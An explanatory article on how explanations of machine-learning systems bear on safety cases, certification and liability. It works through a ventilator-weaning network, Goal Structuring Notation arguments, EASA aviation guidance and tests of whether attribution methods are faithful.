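# How explanations of AI systems bear on verification, safety assurance and responsibility for harm

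## What do explanation, assurance and responsibility mean here?

An explanation of an AI system is an account, in terms a person can use, of why the system gave a particular output or how it works in general. Research on producing such accounts is called explainable AI, or XAI. Most of it concerns machine learning, where developers fit a model to data instead of writing out its rules. Developers, regulators and courts often expect explanations to help show that a system meets its requirements, argue that it is safe to use, and decide who is responsible when it causes harm. People disagree about how much explanations can do. Some think nobody should rely on a system they cannot explain. Others would accept a good enough record in testing, and some critics worry that explanations can lead people to blame the wrong person.

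### A model that advises on ventilators

A patient in intensive care who cannot breathe unaided may depend on a mechanical ventilator, which pushes air through a tube in the windpipe. If staff remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back in a hurry, but leaving it in too long prolongs the risk of pneumonia and other complications. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, trained a neural network on hospital records to advise on when to remove the tube. The network uses 25 facts about a patient, including age, heart rate, level of sedation and the ventilator's settings, to predict whether the patient will be ready to come off the ventilator within the hour.

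The team had not used its network on patients, and models of this kind are still mostly confined to research. Bakos, Szabó and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning models predicting extubation success in mechanically ventilated patients*, reviewed 26 studies, found that only five had tested a model on outside data, and judged the models not ready for routine use. Suppose a hospital adopted such a network, a doctor followed its advice to remove a breathing tube, and the patient was harmed because the tube came out too early. Who would want an explanation, and what would they want explained?

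The developer would have wanted an explanation long before that night, to find out why the network makes mistakes and how to fix it. Perhaps the training records came from patients unlike this hospital's. A regulator deciding whether to approve the network wants to know what it relies on across all the patients it will advise on, rather than in any single case, and whether age, sex or ethnicity affects its advice. Test scores may not show this. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) compared two ventilator networks of nearly equal accuracy and found that only one gave age and gender much weight.

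A doctor at the bedside has a few minutes to make a decision about one patient. The doctor is a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, or can override, an AI system's output, and needs enough information to decide which to do. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* likewise describes these tools as complementing clinical judgment, not replacing it. An accident investigator later reconstructs what the network received and returned, but also has to ask whether the same failure could affect the next patient, or another hospital with the same software.

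A court deciding liability soon asks about people as well as the network, including what the manufacturer told the hospital and whether it was reasonable for the doctor to follow the system's advice. In 2021 McDermid and colleagues thought it unclear whether a doctor who scrutinises such advice too little breaches a duty of care. They also count the patient among those with a claim to an explanation, since patients never use the software themselves but may want to contest its recommendation.

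Several of these questions cannot be answered by examining the network. The weight it gives to an input reflects how much that input improved accuracy during training, and people chose the training data and decided which errors to tolerate. Someone at the developer decided, perhaps without much discussion, how many premature removals to accept in order to spare other patients extra hours on the machine. An XAI method can help show the consequences of that choice but cannot justify it, and McDermid and colleagues insist that the people who made it must still give their reasons.

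### Kinds of explanation

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines explainability as a property of an AI system that enables "a given human audience" to understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. The specification notes that the field uses its terms inconsistently, and the methods grouped under explainability have rather little in common.

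The most direct approach is to build an interpretable model, meaning one that people can read, such as a short decision tree: if the patient is awake and calm and needs little extra oxygen, advise removal, and otherwise wait. The rule is also the explanation. Jia and colleagues caution that this advantage fades as the number of inputs grows, because nobody can keep a tree with hundreds of branches in mind.

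Developers who prefer an opaque model, usually because it performs better, can add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to an output. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) give an example from a hospital in Taiwan in *AI prediction of extubation success within a novel three-stage liberation framework*. They used the records of 5,202 patients who had already passed a trial of breathing on their own to develop a model that predicts whether a patient will manage without the breathing tube for 48 hours after its removal. They explained its predictions with SHAP, which treats the inputs as players in a cooperative game and divides the prediction among them as if it were the winnings.

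The model's most influential input was the level of oxygen in the patient's blood relative to the amount supplied. The second was the hospital department that had admitted the patient, with surgical patients more likely to succeed. The department probably stands in for the patient's original condition, since being on a surgical ward presumably does not itself improve lung function. The attribution shows that the model uses this input but does not explain why.

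A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input for which the model would have given a different output. Chen and colleagues show something close to this. Their prototype gave a 66-year-old man a 35.1% chance of success, which rose to 72.5% when they entered better values for seven of his readings. Methods that generate counterfactuals automatically search for a small, plausible change and leave fixed any facts that treatment can't alter, such as age. Either way, the result describes how the model responds to numbers. For example, one of the seven readings was a pressure that staff set on the ventilator, and lowering it would improve the model's inputs without making the man any stronger.

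Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internal representations and computations. *Responsible AI development, are explanations enough?*, a blog post from the Dutch technical universities' group 4TU Ethics and Technology, gives the hypothetical example of an engineer whose self-driving car mistakes every stop sign for a speed sign. The usual remedy is to retrain the system on new data without knowing whether that will fix the error. With a good enough understanding of the internals, the engineer could find the part of the network that confuses the signs, alter it, and check that the output changes. According to the post, theory lags behind practice here because researchers do not yet know exactly what their interventions act on.

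Language models also produce a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Given the ventilated patient's notes, a model might write that the sedation has worn off and the oxygen requirement has fallen, and then recommend removing the tube. ISO/IEC list "rationale-based processing", in which the answer depends on the text, separately from "rationale generation as auxiliary output", in which the text only accompanies the answer. A trace may be either, even if it reads like a colleague thinking aloud.

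Explanations of all these kinds also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the advice about the man in bed four. A global explanation concerns the model as a whole. Researchers often build a global explanation by averaging local ones, as Chen and colleagues did when they ranked inputs by their average influence over all patients. But an input with a tiny average score may decide the outcome for a few unusual patients, so a regulator's ranking can be correct and still mislead a doctor treating one of them.

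### Verification, validation and assurance

In safety engineering, verification means showing by objective evidence that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation means showing by objective evidence that it serves its intended use. Suppose the ventilator network must return its advice within a minute of new readings. Engineers can verify that with a clock. Even if the network always met the time limit, it would fail validation if its advice didn't help doctors make decisions.

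Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave as intended, including safely, in the setting where people use it. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), an international vocabulary standard, ties assurance to a specific claim about a system rather than to the system in general. It defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that a well-defined property stays within stated limits, for a stated time and under stated conditions, with a stated degree of uncertainty. Jia and colleagues give the safety requirement "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely" (extubation is the removal of the breathing tube). This sensible requirement falls well short of a claim in that sense until someone specifies how timely the predictions must be, how reliably they must meet that standard, and for which patients.

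A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence can include test results, a hazard analysis and, if XAI works as hoped, explanations. The argument has to show why each piece of evidence bears on the claim, so good results without this reasoning do not make a safety case.

Machine learning makes all of this harder, beginning with the requirements. For conventional safety-critical software, engineers write requirements down, turn them into a design and then into code, and test the parts as they assemble them. Developers tend to use machine learning where nobody can write the requirements. For example, no one has a complete rule for when a patient is ready to breathe unaided, or for what a pedestrian looks like. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, call such systems "under-specified"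 because they reach their goals without explicit instructions. Developers often use human performance as the standard to beat instead. But as Jia and colleagues point out, doctors differ from one another, the same doctor varies over time, and two good doctors may disagree about the best treatment.

The other difficulty is that nobody can read the learned model as they would read code. An inspector can find and check the line of an ordinary program that deals with low oxygen, but a trained network's behaviour is spread over many numbers, which need not correspond to anything a clinician would recognise. The software around the network is still ordinary software, and Jia and colleagues see no role for XAI in checking it. They want XAI for the learned part, where doctors can partly make up for the missing specification by examining what drives the predictions.

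*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) notes that the two clinical-safety standards NHS Digital issued for health software in England do not explicitly address whether anyone can interpret a model. It proposes making explanation a routine part of the safety process.

### What "responsible" can mean

If the harmed patient's family asks who was responsible, they could mean at least four things. Porter and colleagues, adapting a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish between causing something, having a duty or task, being legally liable, and being morally responsible, which can include deserving blame. Different parties can be responsible for the same event in different senses. The network's advice helped cause the early removal, and the doctor had a duty to watch over the patient. The law might make the hospital or the manufacturer pay, while a manager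 who cancelled the training sessions on the new software might deserve the most blame. On Porter and colleagues' account, the network can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot be liable or deserve blame.

### The chain people expect

Much writing on explainable AI assumes that an explanation reveals what drove the model's output, and that this knowledge counts as evidence that the system is safe. It also assumes that if harm occurs anyway, the explanation shows what went wrong and therefore who failed.

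Some papers connect explanation to assurance, and others connect it to responsibility. *Explainable AI* (2026) proposes explanation as a way to achieve formal certification, since it would give regulators and experts a trail to examine much as they examine verification and validation results today. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) holds that, after harm, people must be able to trace a system's reasoning to diagnose the failure and assign responsibility. In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) compare an "Oracle" that gives no explanations with an "AI Colleague" that does, and argue that the difference affects how the law should divide liability between a medical practitioner or facility and the manufacturer.

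An explanation first has to be true of the model. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model actually computes. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes this from whether the model's decision was correct. For example, only about 23% of the test patients for whom the Taiwanese model predicted failure did fail, so most of those predictions would still be wrong even if each came with a flawless attribution. A model can also give good advice with a false explanation of how it arrived at it.

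A true explanation may still have little to do with the claim. Suppose the network does rely most on blood oxygen, as a clinician would hope. That is some reassurance, but it does not establish how often the advice comes too early. In the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary, an argument is valid only if the truth of its premises guarantees the conclusion, and sound only if the premises are also true. An unfaithful explanation adds a false premise to the safety case, while a faithful explanation of the wrong thing adds a true premise but still leaves the conclusion without a guarantee.

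The person who receives an explanation must also be able to act on it. Phillips and colleagues note that this requirement can conflict with accuracy, because a detailed explanation may reflect the system's workings but be useless to its audience, while a short one is easy to follow but leaves out much of what happened. An explanation's usefulness also depends on the circumstances. McDermid and colleagues doubt that an explanation delivered while an automated car is moving would help its driver, though investigators might learn a good deal from one after a crash. A judge has months to study the same material but has to decide about people's conduct, and a ranking of the system's inputs contains no information about that.

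## How does an explanation become evidence in a safety case?

A chart of the inputs that matter most to a ventilator network can serve as evidence only if someone states which claim it supports and why. Safety engineers often draw this reasoning as a diagram, which makes it easier to see where a piece of evidence does not fully support its claim.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a common way to draw such diagrams. Each claim, called a goal, goes in a rectangle. The top goal is usually too broad for a single test to establish, so the developer splits it into narrower goals, and keeps splitting until a piece of evidence can support each one. Circles at the bottom of the tree refer to this evidence, which GSN calls "solutions". A rhombus states the strategy behind a split when the reason for it isn't obvious. The developer can also attach context, such as the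 definition of the model. A small diamond marks a goal whose argument is still missing or incomplete.

In a GSN diagram, arrows join these elements. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems* (Ward and Habli, 2020) explains that a solid arrow means "supported by" and a hollow one means "in context of". A solid arrow from a goal to a test result shows that the developer thinks the result supports the goal, but not why. Another layout, Claims–Arguments–Evidence, has a separate place for the reason, called the argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Readers of a GSN diagram often have to supply that rule themselves, and when the evidence is an explanation, the rule tends to be the doubtful part.

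Developers can build part of the tree from the standard GSN arguments in Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), guidance that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. AMLAS follows a model's development stage by stage and identifies the evidence developers should produce for those arguments. Jia and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AMLAS, thought that guidance of this kind set good objectives but gave too little detail on how to meet them. They used their ventilator network to try out explanation methods as one way to do this.

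### The argument for the ventilator network

The top goal in their diagram is that the network meets its safety requirement, which is stated rather vaguely as "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". They argue for this goal by going through the stages of development, from preparing the data to verifying and validating the finished model. The resulting tree has sixteen goals and six pieces of evidence, three of which come from explanation methods. The main branches are as follows.

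| Goal | Evidence offered | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The data are conformant, complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | None | Undeveloped |
| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | Scores of six kinds of model | Developed |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions | Partly developed |
| The software is correctly built and gives repeatable results | None | Undeveloped |
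| The model performs well | The same scores | Developed |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Partly developed |
| The model has a valid clinical association | A ranking of inputs, compared with clinical evidence | Developed |

The team trained all six models on MIMIC-III, a freely accessible database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They scored each model by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who is ready to come off the ventilator above one who isn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A convolutional neural network, which builds its predictions from local patterns in the data, scored 0.923. Logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results, scored 0.827, and a decision tree scored 0.808.

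Jia and colleagues hold that developers should prefer an interpretable model if it performs about as well as an opaque one. Here the gap was nearly ten points, so they chose the convolutional network and used post-hoc methods to explain it. That choice is defensible, but the comparison is somewhat limited. It includes only two models they call intrinsically interpretable and leaves out others on their own list, such as additive models. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored only 0.748. Forests usually beat single trees, so the alternatives may not have had much tuning. An ordinary neural network scored only 0.784, worse than logistic regression, so the advantage came from the convolutional network rather than from opaque models in general.

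The same scores are also the only evidence for the goal that the model performs well, but they support this goal less strongly. Beating five alternatives doesn't show that a model is good enough to use on patients. Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured arguments, list reliance on comparisons without an explicit threshold among the gaps they wanted their own templates to fill. AUC also summarises performance over every possible cut-off, whereas a hospital would use one. The hospital needs to know how many patients the network would take off the ventilator too early at that cut-off.

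### Deciding which patients to learn from

Some patients in the records needed their breathing tube put back within 48 hours of its removal. Jia and colleagues were unsure whether to train the network on these cases of extubation failure. The causes of failure are complex, but some research suggests that removing the tube too early is one of them. A network trained on premature removals might recommend removing the tube too early in other patients.

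They trained the network twice, once with these patients and once without. Overall accuracy changed too little to settle the matter. They then randomly picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. According to the records, this patient should have stayed on the ventilator. The network trained without the failures got this right, while the other predicted that the patient would be ready to come off it within the hour.

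To find out why, the team used influence functions, which estimate how the error on one test case would change if a single training record counted for slightly more. The direct way to measure this would be to remove each record in turn and retrain, which takes far too long with a large dataset. For a training record z and a test patient t, the estimate is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how record z pulls on the network's parameters. H is a matrix describing how the loss curves around the trained parameters, and multiplying the pull by −H⁻¹ estimates how far the parameters would move. Multiplying by ∇L(t) then gives the effect of that movement on the error for patient t. If the result is positive, giving the record more weight would make the prediction for that patient worse.

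Three of the fifteen most harmful training records came from patients whose extubation had failed. Among the most influential records from such patients, more had worsened the prediction than improved it. The team therefore excluded them all and continued with that version of the network. In the diagram, this analysis supports the goal that the choice of trained model respects the safety requirement.

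The decision may well be right, but the evidence for it is weak. Whether three failures out of fifteen is a lot depends on how common failures were in the training data. If a fifth of the patients had failed, a random group of fifteen would include about three failures on average. The analysis also covers only one patient, and the excluded records might have helped with others.

Leaving these patients out also means that the network has no examples of patients who seemed ready to the staff but turned out not to be. Judging such patients ready is the mistake that a timely prediction should avoid. The influence scores are evidence against the records only as they were labelled, so perhaps the team could have relabelled them as "not ready" instead of dropping them. The most useful evidence for this goal would be a count of premature removals by each network over the whole test set, which does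 not require an explanation method.

### Comparing the network with a checklist

Jia and colleagues next used a feature attribution method called DeepLIFT. It compares the activity of each unit in a network with its activity for a reference input, and traces the difference back to give each input feature a score. They averaged the scores over the whole dataset to rank the 25 features.

The patient's level of sedation ranked first, followed by the proportion of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode, and two measures of air pressure. The second of these, PEEP, is the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of a breath. Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. The team compared this ranking with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators. The checklist starts with whether the patient is "cooperative and pain free" and includes oxygen and PEEP.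 They also consulted clinicians, and concluded that the network had a valid clinical association.

They showed clinicians a ranking instead of a set of rules because developers tend to use machine learning for decisions that have no agreed rules, and because doctors can more easily agree on which factors matter than on exactly how to combine them. A ranking can also expose a bad model. For example, McDermid and colleagues compared two almost equally accurate ventilator networks, only one of which gave age and gender much weight. The accuracy figures did not show this difference.

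A reassuring ranking is weaker evidence than an alarming one. Jia and colleagues define clinical association as an evidence-supported link between the system's output and the patient's condition, but DeepLIFT concerns the link between the inputs and the output. Doctors know that sedation and oxygen affect whether a patient can breathe unaided, and the ranking indicates that these inputs affect the network's advice, but the network could still combine them badly. It might give sedation the right overall importance but still misjudge lightly sedated patients. Comparing the network's advice with what happened to patients would test the association much more directly.

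The ranking might also match clinical practice so well because the network had learned to detect when staff were preparing for a removal. Staff choose the ventilator's mode, oxygen supply and PEEP, as well as the amount of sedation, and they typically reduce this support when they think a patient is nearly ready to breathe alone. A network that detected these reductions could predict removals quite accurately. Its most important inputs would agree with the checklist, because the staff were presumably working through something similar, but its advice would add little to what they already thought.

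The scores also depend on the reference input. The team used the lowest value in the dataset for every input, but a living patient is unlikely to have the lowest recorded heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen all at once. A more realistic reference patient might have produced a different ranking.

### Flipping the advice for one patient

To assess robustness, Jia and colleagues used counterfactual explanations. They took the record of a 78-year-old woman, an emergency admission on pure oxygen, for whom the network's output was 0.93. An output above 0.5 meant that she should stay on the ventilator. A program called DiCE searched for altered versions of her record that would reverse this advice. It found three, with outputs of 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. Two changed five inputs and the other changed nine. The team took five changes as the minimum needed to flip the prediction and concluded that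 the network was robust in her case.

Five is the smallest number of changes among the results of one search. All three versions lower PEEP from 10 to 5, change the ventilator's mode, and replace "no result" with "successfully completed" for the spontaneous breathing trial, in which staff check whether a patient can manage with little help from the machine. The version that scored 0.44 adds only a slightly faster breathing rate and somewhat less oxygen in the blood. Neither would make a doctor more inclined to remove the tube, so the three shared changes may have been enough. Anyone with access to the network could quickly test that combination. Ruling out every smaller set of changes is much harder and requires a mathematical proof rather than a search.

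DiCE favours plausible and varied counterfactuals as well as near ones, so those it returns may not be the nearest. The number of altered inputs is also a crude measure of distance, since five tiny changes may amount to less than one large one. To score robustness over many patients, Jia and colleagues suggest using the straight-line distance between the original record and the altered one. A hospital might care more about particular errors than about overall distance. For example, a nurse who enters a successful breathing trial in the wrong patient's record changes only one input, but that change appears in all three counterfactuals.

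The woman's score was also far from the cut-off. A much smaller change would probably flip the advice for a patient with a score of 0.55, so the network's robustness would matter more in that case. Jia and colleagues accept that one patient cannot show that a model is robust, and they mark this goal as needing further work.

### The goals left open

Two goals in the diagram have no argument under them. One concerns the data, which Jia and colleagues had discussed in earlier work. Here they say that explaining how the data meet the five criteria in the table can matter at least as much as explaining the model. Some of this is technical, such as checking that every patient's weight is in the same units. But someone also has to judge whether the patients in the training data are relevant to those the network will advise on. One member of the team works at a hospital in Bradford, which can't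 assume that its patients resemble those in Boston.

The other undeveloped goal is that the software is correctly built and reliable. The team would leave this to established methods, such as tracing each part of the code to a specification and analysing the code for bugs without running it. One goal for training is also partly open, because influence functions can't show that the developers chose suitable training settings.

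Jia and colleagues state that their evidence is not sufficient to justify using the network on patients, and that clinical trials will often be necessary. It is fair to treat their diagram as a demonstration of where explanations might fit. But the branches that depend on explanation are among the most fully developed, while those for the data and the software, on which everything else depends, have only a diamond marking them as undeveloped. A reader who skimmed the diagram could easily conclude that explanations support more of the argument than they do.

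### When is an explanation good enough?

A developer who uses an explanation as evidence should also be able to defend the explanation. Ward and Habli offer a reusable argument for this, written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and the developer fills in the model, the context and what "interpretable" means. The developer then has to show that the explanation uses the right method, is given to the right audience at the right time and in the right setting, and has a format that this audience can understand.

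The method must supply the right type of explanation, such as a local one for a doctor treating a single patient, and be faithful enough to the model. The explanation must also be available where it is needed, because one that engineers can generate in their office is useless to a doctor who can't open it on the ward. Ward and Habli suggest that a diagnostic system may need to explain every prediction, while an autonomous vehicle may need explanations only after an incident. They also expect developers to want mostly global explanations while they design a model, and users to want local ones once it is in service.

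Ward and Habli's worked example is a DeepMind system that looks for disease in scans of the retina. One neural network turns the scan into a map of the different tissues, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Eye doctors reason in much the same order, so they can follow the system's logic and inspect the map beside each diagnosis. Ward and Habli count this two-step explanation as faithful by definition, because the system works in those two steps.

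That holds for the connection between the two networks, but neither network is itself interpretable, as Ward and Habli acknowledge. A doctor can compare the map with the scan and notice that the first network has mislabelled some fluid. But if the map is correct and the diagnosis is wrong, the two-step structure doesn't show why. Still, the doctor can check an intermediate result against something other than the system's own account, which most post-hoc explanations don't allow.

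Applying the pattern to the ventilator network would expose a missing piece of evidence. Jia and colleagues include a goal stating that DeepLIFT is a reasonable choice of method. They support it with general advantages, such as DeepLIFT's ability to give useful scores where gradient-based methods would return zero. These advantages are reasons to expect DeepLIFT to work well on networks of this type, but they don't show that its scores are faithful to this particular network. *Explainable AI* recommends explanation as an aid to certification, but it also calls for tests of whether explanations are faithful and stable.

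Ward and Habli warn that even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can mislead people. The explanation may not capture causes, several quite different explanations may match equally well, and a small change to the input may produce a very different explanation. They had not yet tried the pattern with practitioners, and they intended it as one part of a wider assurance case. A developer could complete every branch of the pattern for a model that people understand well but should not use.

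### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out unusually detailed expectations for explanations. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, has nine objectives for the explanations needed by engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, and ten for those needed by users such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

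A company seeking approval should identify which engineers and authorities need an explanation, what they need it for, and which methods will provide it. EASA expects these explanations to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect leftover bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviours. An explanation may well reveal that a runway detector responds to something irrelevant, such as the colour of the grass, but even a hundred explanations that reveal no such problem can't establish that the detector has no unintended behaviours.

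The other six objectives in this group have less to do with the reasons for outputs. EASA wants the system to indicate how confident it is in an output, and to monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits. It also wants a record of the data that investigators would need to explain the system's behaviour later. A warning that the weather is outside the conditions for which the developers approved a camera system may be more useful in a safety case than a picture of the pixels that mattered. The warning does not explain any of the system's outputs, but it bears directly on whether the test results still apply.

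EASA also puts assurance before explanation. Its "learning assurance" process controls how developers prepare data, train a model and test it, and EASA holds that without the resulting confidence, "AI explainability is impractical." This reverses the common idea that people explain a model to gain confidence in it. EASA still expects explanation methods to help, because it accepts that learning assurance may reveal too little about the inside of a neural network. But on its account, nobody should use an explanation to make up for poor evidence of performance.

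How much explanation a user needs depends on how the system and the user divide the work. A display that makes nearby aircraft easier to spot needs no explanation beyond what existing design rules require. An assistant that recommends where to divert a flight needs more, because the pilot has to decide whether to accept the recommendation. If an aircraft has no human user, EASA sees no need for explanations during operation, though it still expects engineers, authorities and investigators to have explanations.

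EASA defines an explanation as relevant if the user can use it to judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. The explanation should also be clear, timely, and as detailed as the task requires. For example, a system that can lower an aircraft's undercarriage should tell the crew before it does so, because lowering it affects how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, the explanation may have to wait until afterwards. Pilots can also learn in training how the system generally behaves, and then work out some explanations for themselves.

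Under another objective, the company should ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA suggests ways to meet the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but none for this one. The company therefore has very little guidance on how to show that an explanation is true rather than just usable.

These expectations are guidance, and EASA is still turning its AI work into rules. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) described the formal specifications it had published in November 2025 as a proposal. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as planning a second proposal to link the framework to existing aviation regulations. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation and to techniques such as reinforcement learning, where a system learns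 by trial and error. In the September paper, EASA asks for explanation at a level "fit for the safety and operational context" and lists questions that authorities might put to a company, including how its validation evidence connects to the safety assessment. A developer has to answer much the same question when drawing a GSN diagram.

### Medical devices and models that change

In the ventilator study, Jia and colleagues took their goals for checking the finished model from two medical-device documents, a framework that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed in 2019 and 2017 guidance from an international forum of device regulators. They combined the two into three objectives: good performance, correctly built software, and output that is clinically meaningful for its intended use. They proposed explanation methods as a way to help meet the third. The documents are too old to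 show what the FDA expects in 2026, but the comparison with aviation is still useful.

In the ventilator study, an explanation is evidence for another claim about the device. EASA often treats the explanation as a requirement in its own right, which a company can verify by checking, for example, that pilots understand it and receive it in time. Passing such a check would show that the pilots have a usable explanation, but not that the system's recommendations are safe. A safety case that relied on both claims would need separate evidence for each.

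Either kind of argument can go out of date. Jia and colleagues want developers to generate new explanations whenever they update a model, because the old ones describe the previous version. For a ventilator network that a hospital controls, this mostly takes discipline. It is harder for an organisation that builds its system on another company's language model. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may change the model without notice, so the organisation might not know that its explanations or test results need replacing.

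## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the model?

EASA asks companies to make sure that their explanations are valid, but does not suggest how to show that they are. This is difficult because people apply explanation methods to models they cannot read, so they usually have no independent account of the model to compare the explanation with. An explanation may also sound right to a doctor or a pilot only because it matches what they already believe. Researchers have therefore devised indirect tests of faithfulness, most of which are better at exposing a false explanation than at confirming a true one.

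### Two correct explanations of one output

Even a model that anyone can read may have two correct explanations that seem to conflict. Suppose a safety controller monitors two parts of a machine and acts on the higher temperature, so that f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂). If the readings are 3 and 2 degrees above normal, the output is 3.

One common explanation is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a single input changes slightly. Near (3, 2) the first reading is higher, so f equals x₁. Its rate of change is 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, so the gradient is (1, 0).

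Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, divide the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline among the inputs. With a baseline of zero, the calculation starts from (0, 0) and switches the inputs to their real values one at a time. It does this in every possible order and averages the change each input makes.

| Order | Change due to x₁ | Change due to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | f(3, 0) − f(0, 0) = 3 | f(3, 2) − f(3, 0) = 0 |
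| x₂ first | f(3, 2) − f(0, 2) = 1 | f(0, 2) − f(0, 0) = 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

The Shapley values are (2, 1), which add up to the output of 3. Both explanations are correct. The gradient describes the effect of a small change to the current input, while the Shapley values divide the output's rise from 0 to 3 between the two inputs.

An engineer who confused what the Shapley value and the gradient measure could do damage. Cooling the second part because its Shapley value is 1 would achieve nothing, since the output stays at 3 even if x₂ falls to zero. An engineer who took the gradient of 0 as proof that the second sensor is useless might remove it, and the controller would then miss that part overheating.

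The Shapley values also depend on the baseline, and become (1, 0) if it is 2 for both readings instead of zero. Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, gives (3, 0) from a baseline of zero. Judging whether a set of scores is true of a model therefore requires knowing what the scores are meant to measure.

### Breaking the model on purpose

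If an explanation depends on what a model has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests for saliency maps, which are pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's output.

In one test, the team replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a new network on them. This network can memorise its training images, but it can only guess on new ones. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't be explaining how images relate to their correct labels.

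The plain gradient and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed however much of the network the team randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of the answer "bird", which is probably why people had found such maps convincing.

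With Integrated Gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. But people judging the maps by eye would have missed that the signs of the scores, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, had become unrelated to the originals.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the data. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. Researchers still use the checks, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the parameter test to a new kind of image model. But a pass only means that the explanation responds to the model, which would also be true of a method that ranked every input in exactly the wrong order.

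### When explanation methods disagree

Another check is to run several explanation methods and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted towards granting it.

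The team then compared six methods on four datasets. Their simplest measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common:

agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

The share of top inputs that two methods have in common can overstate their agreement when there are few inputs. On a dataset of criminal defendants with seven inputs, for example, any two lists of five must share at least three, so agreement can't fall below 0.6. Stricter measures also compare the order of the inputs. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. Agreement was much higher between LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, and a version of SHAP when they ranked large patches of an image, with a correlation of 0.90. But for individual pixels, the correlation between Integrated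 Gradients and a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image was 0.001.

As the temperature example shows, two methods can disagree without either being wrong. But people who use them often can't tell which one suits their question. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, respondents either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to choose.

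Agreement between methods is also weak evidence, because methods that share an assumption can make the same mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that different methods give similar explanations of it. Such a model may well be easier to explain, but the agreement no longer independently confirms the explanations.

### The limits of attribution scores

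Some failures have a mathematical cause that better software can't remove. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, 2022) studied methods with two properties that people usually consider strengths. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if each input to a model that adds up separate effects of its inputs gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

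The problem arises even in models with one input. Suppose two such models both output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the patient in question. The first model's output rises steadily and is still rising at the patient's value. The second's rises to 1.5 and is falling by the time it reaches that value. Completeness requires the input's score to be 1 in both models, even though increasing the input slightly would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

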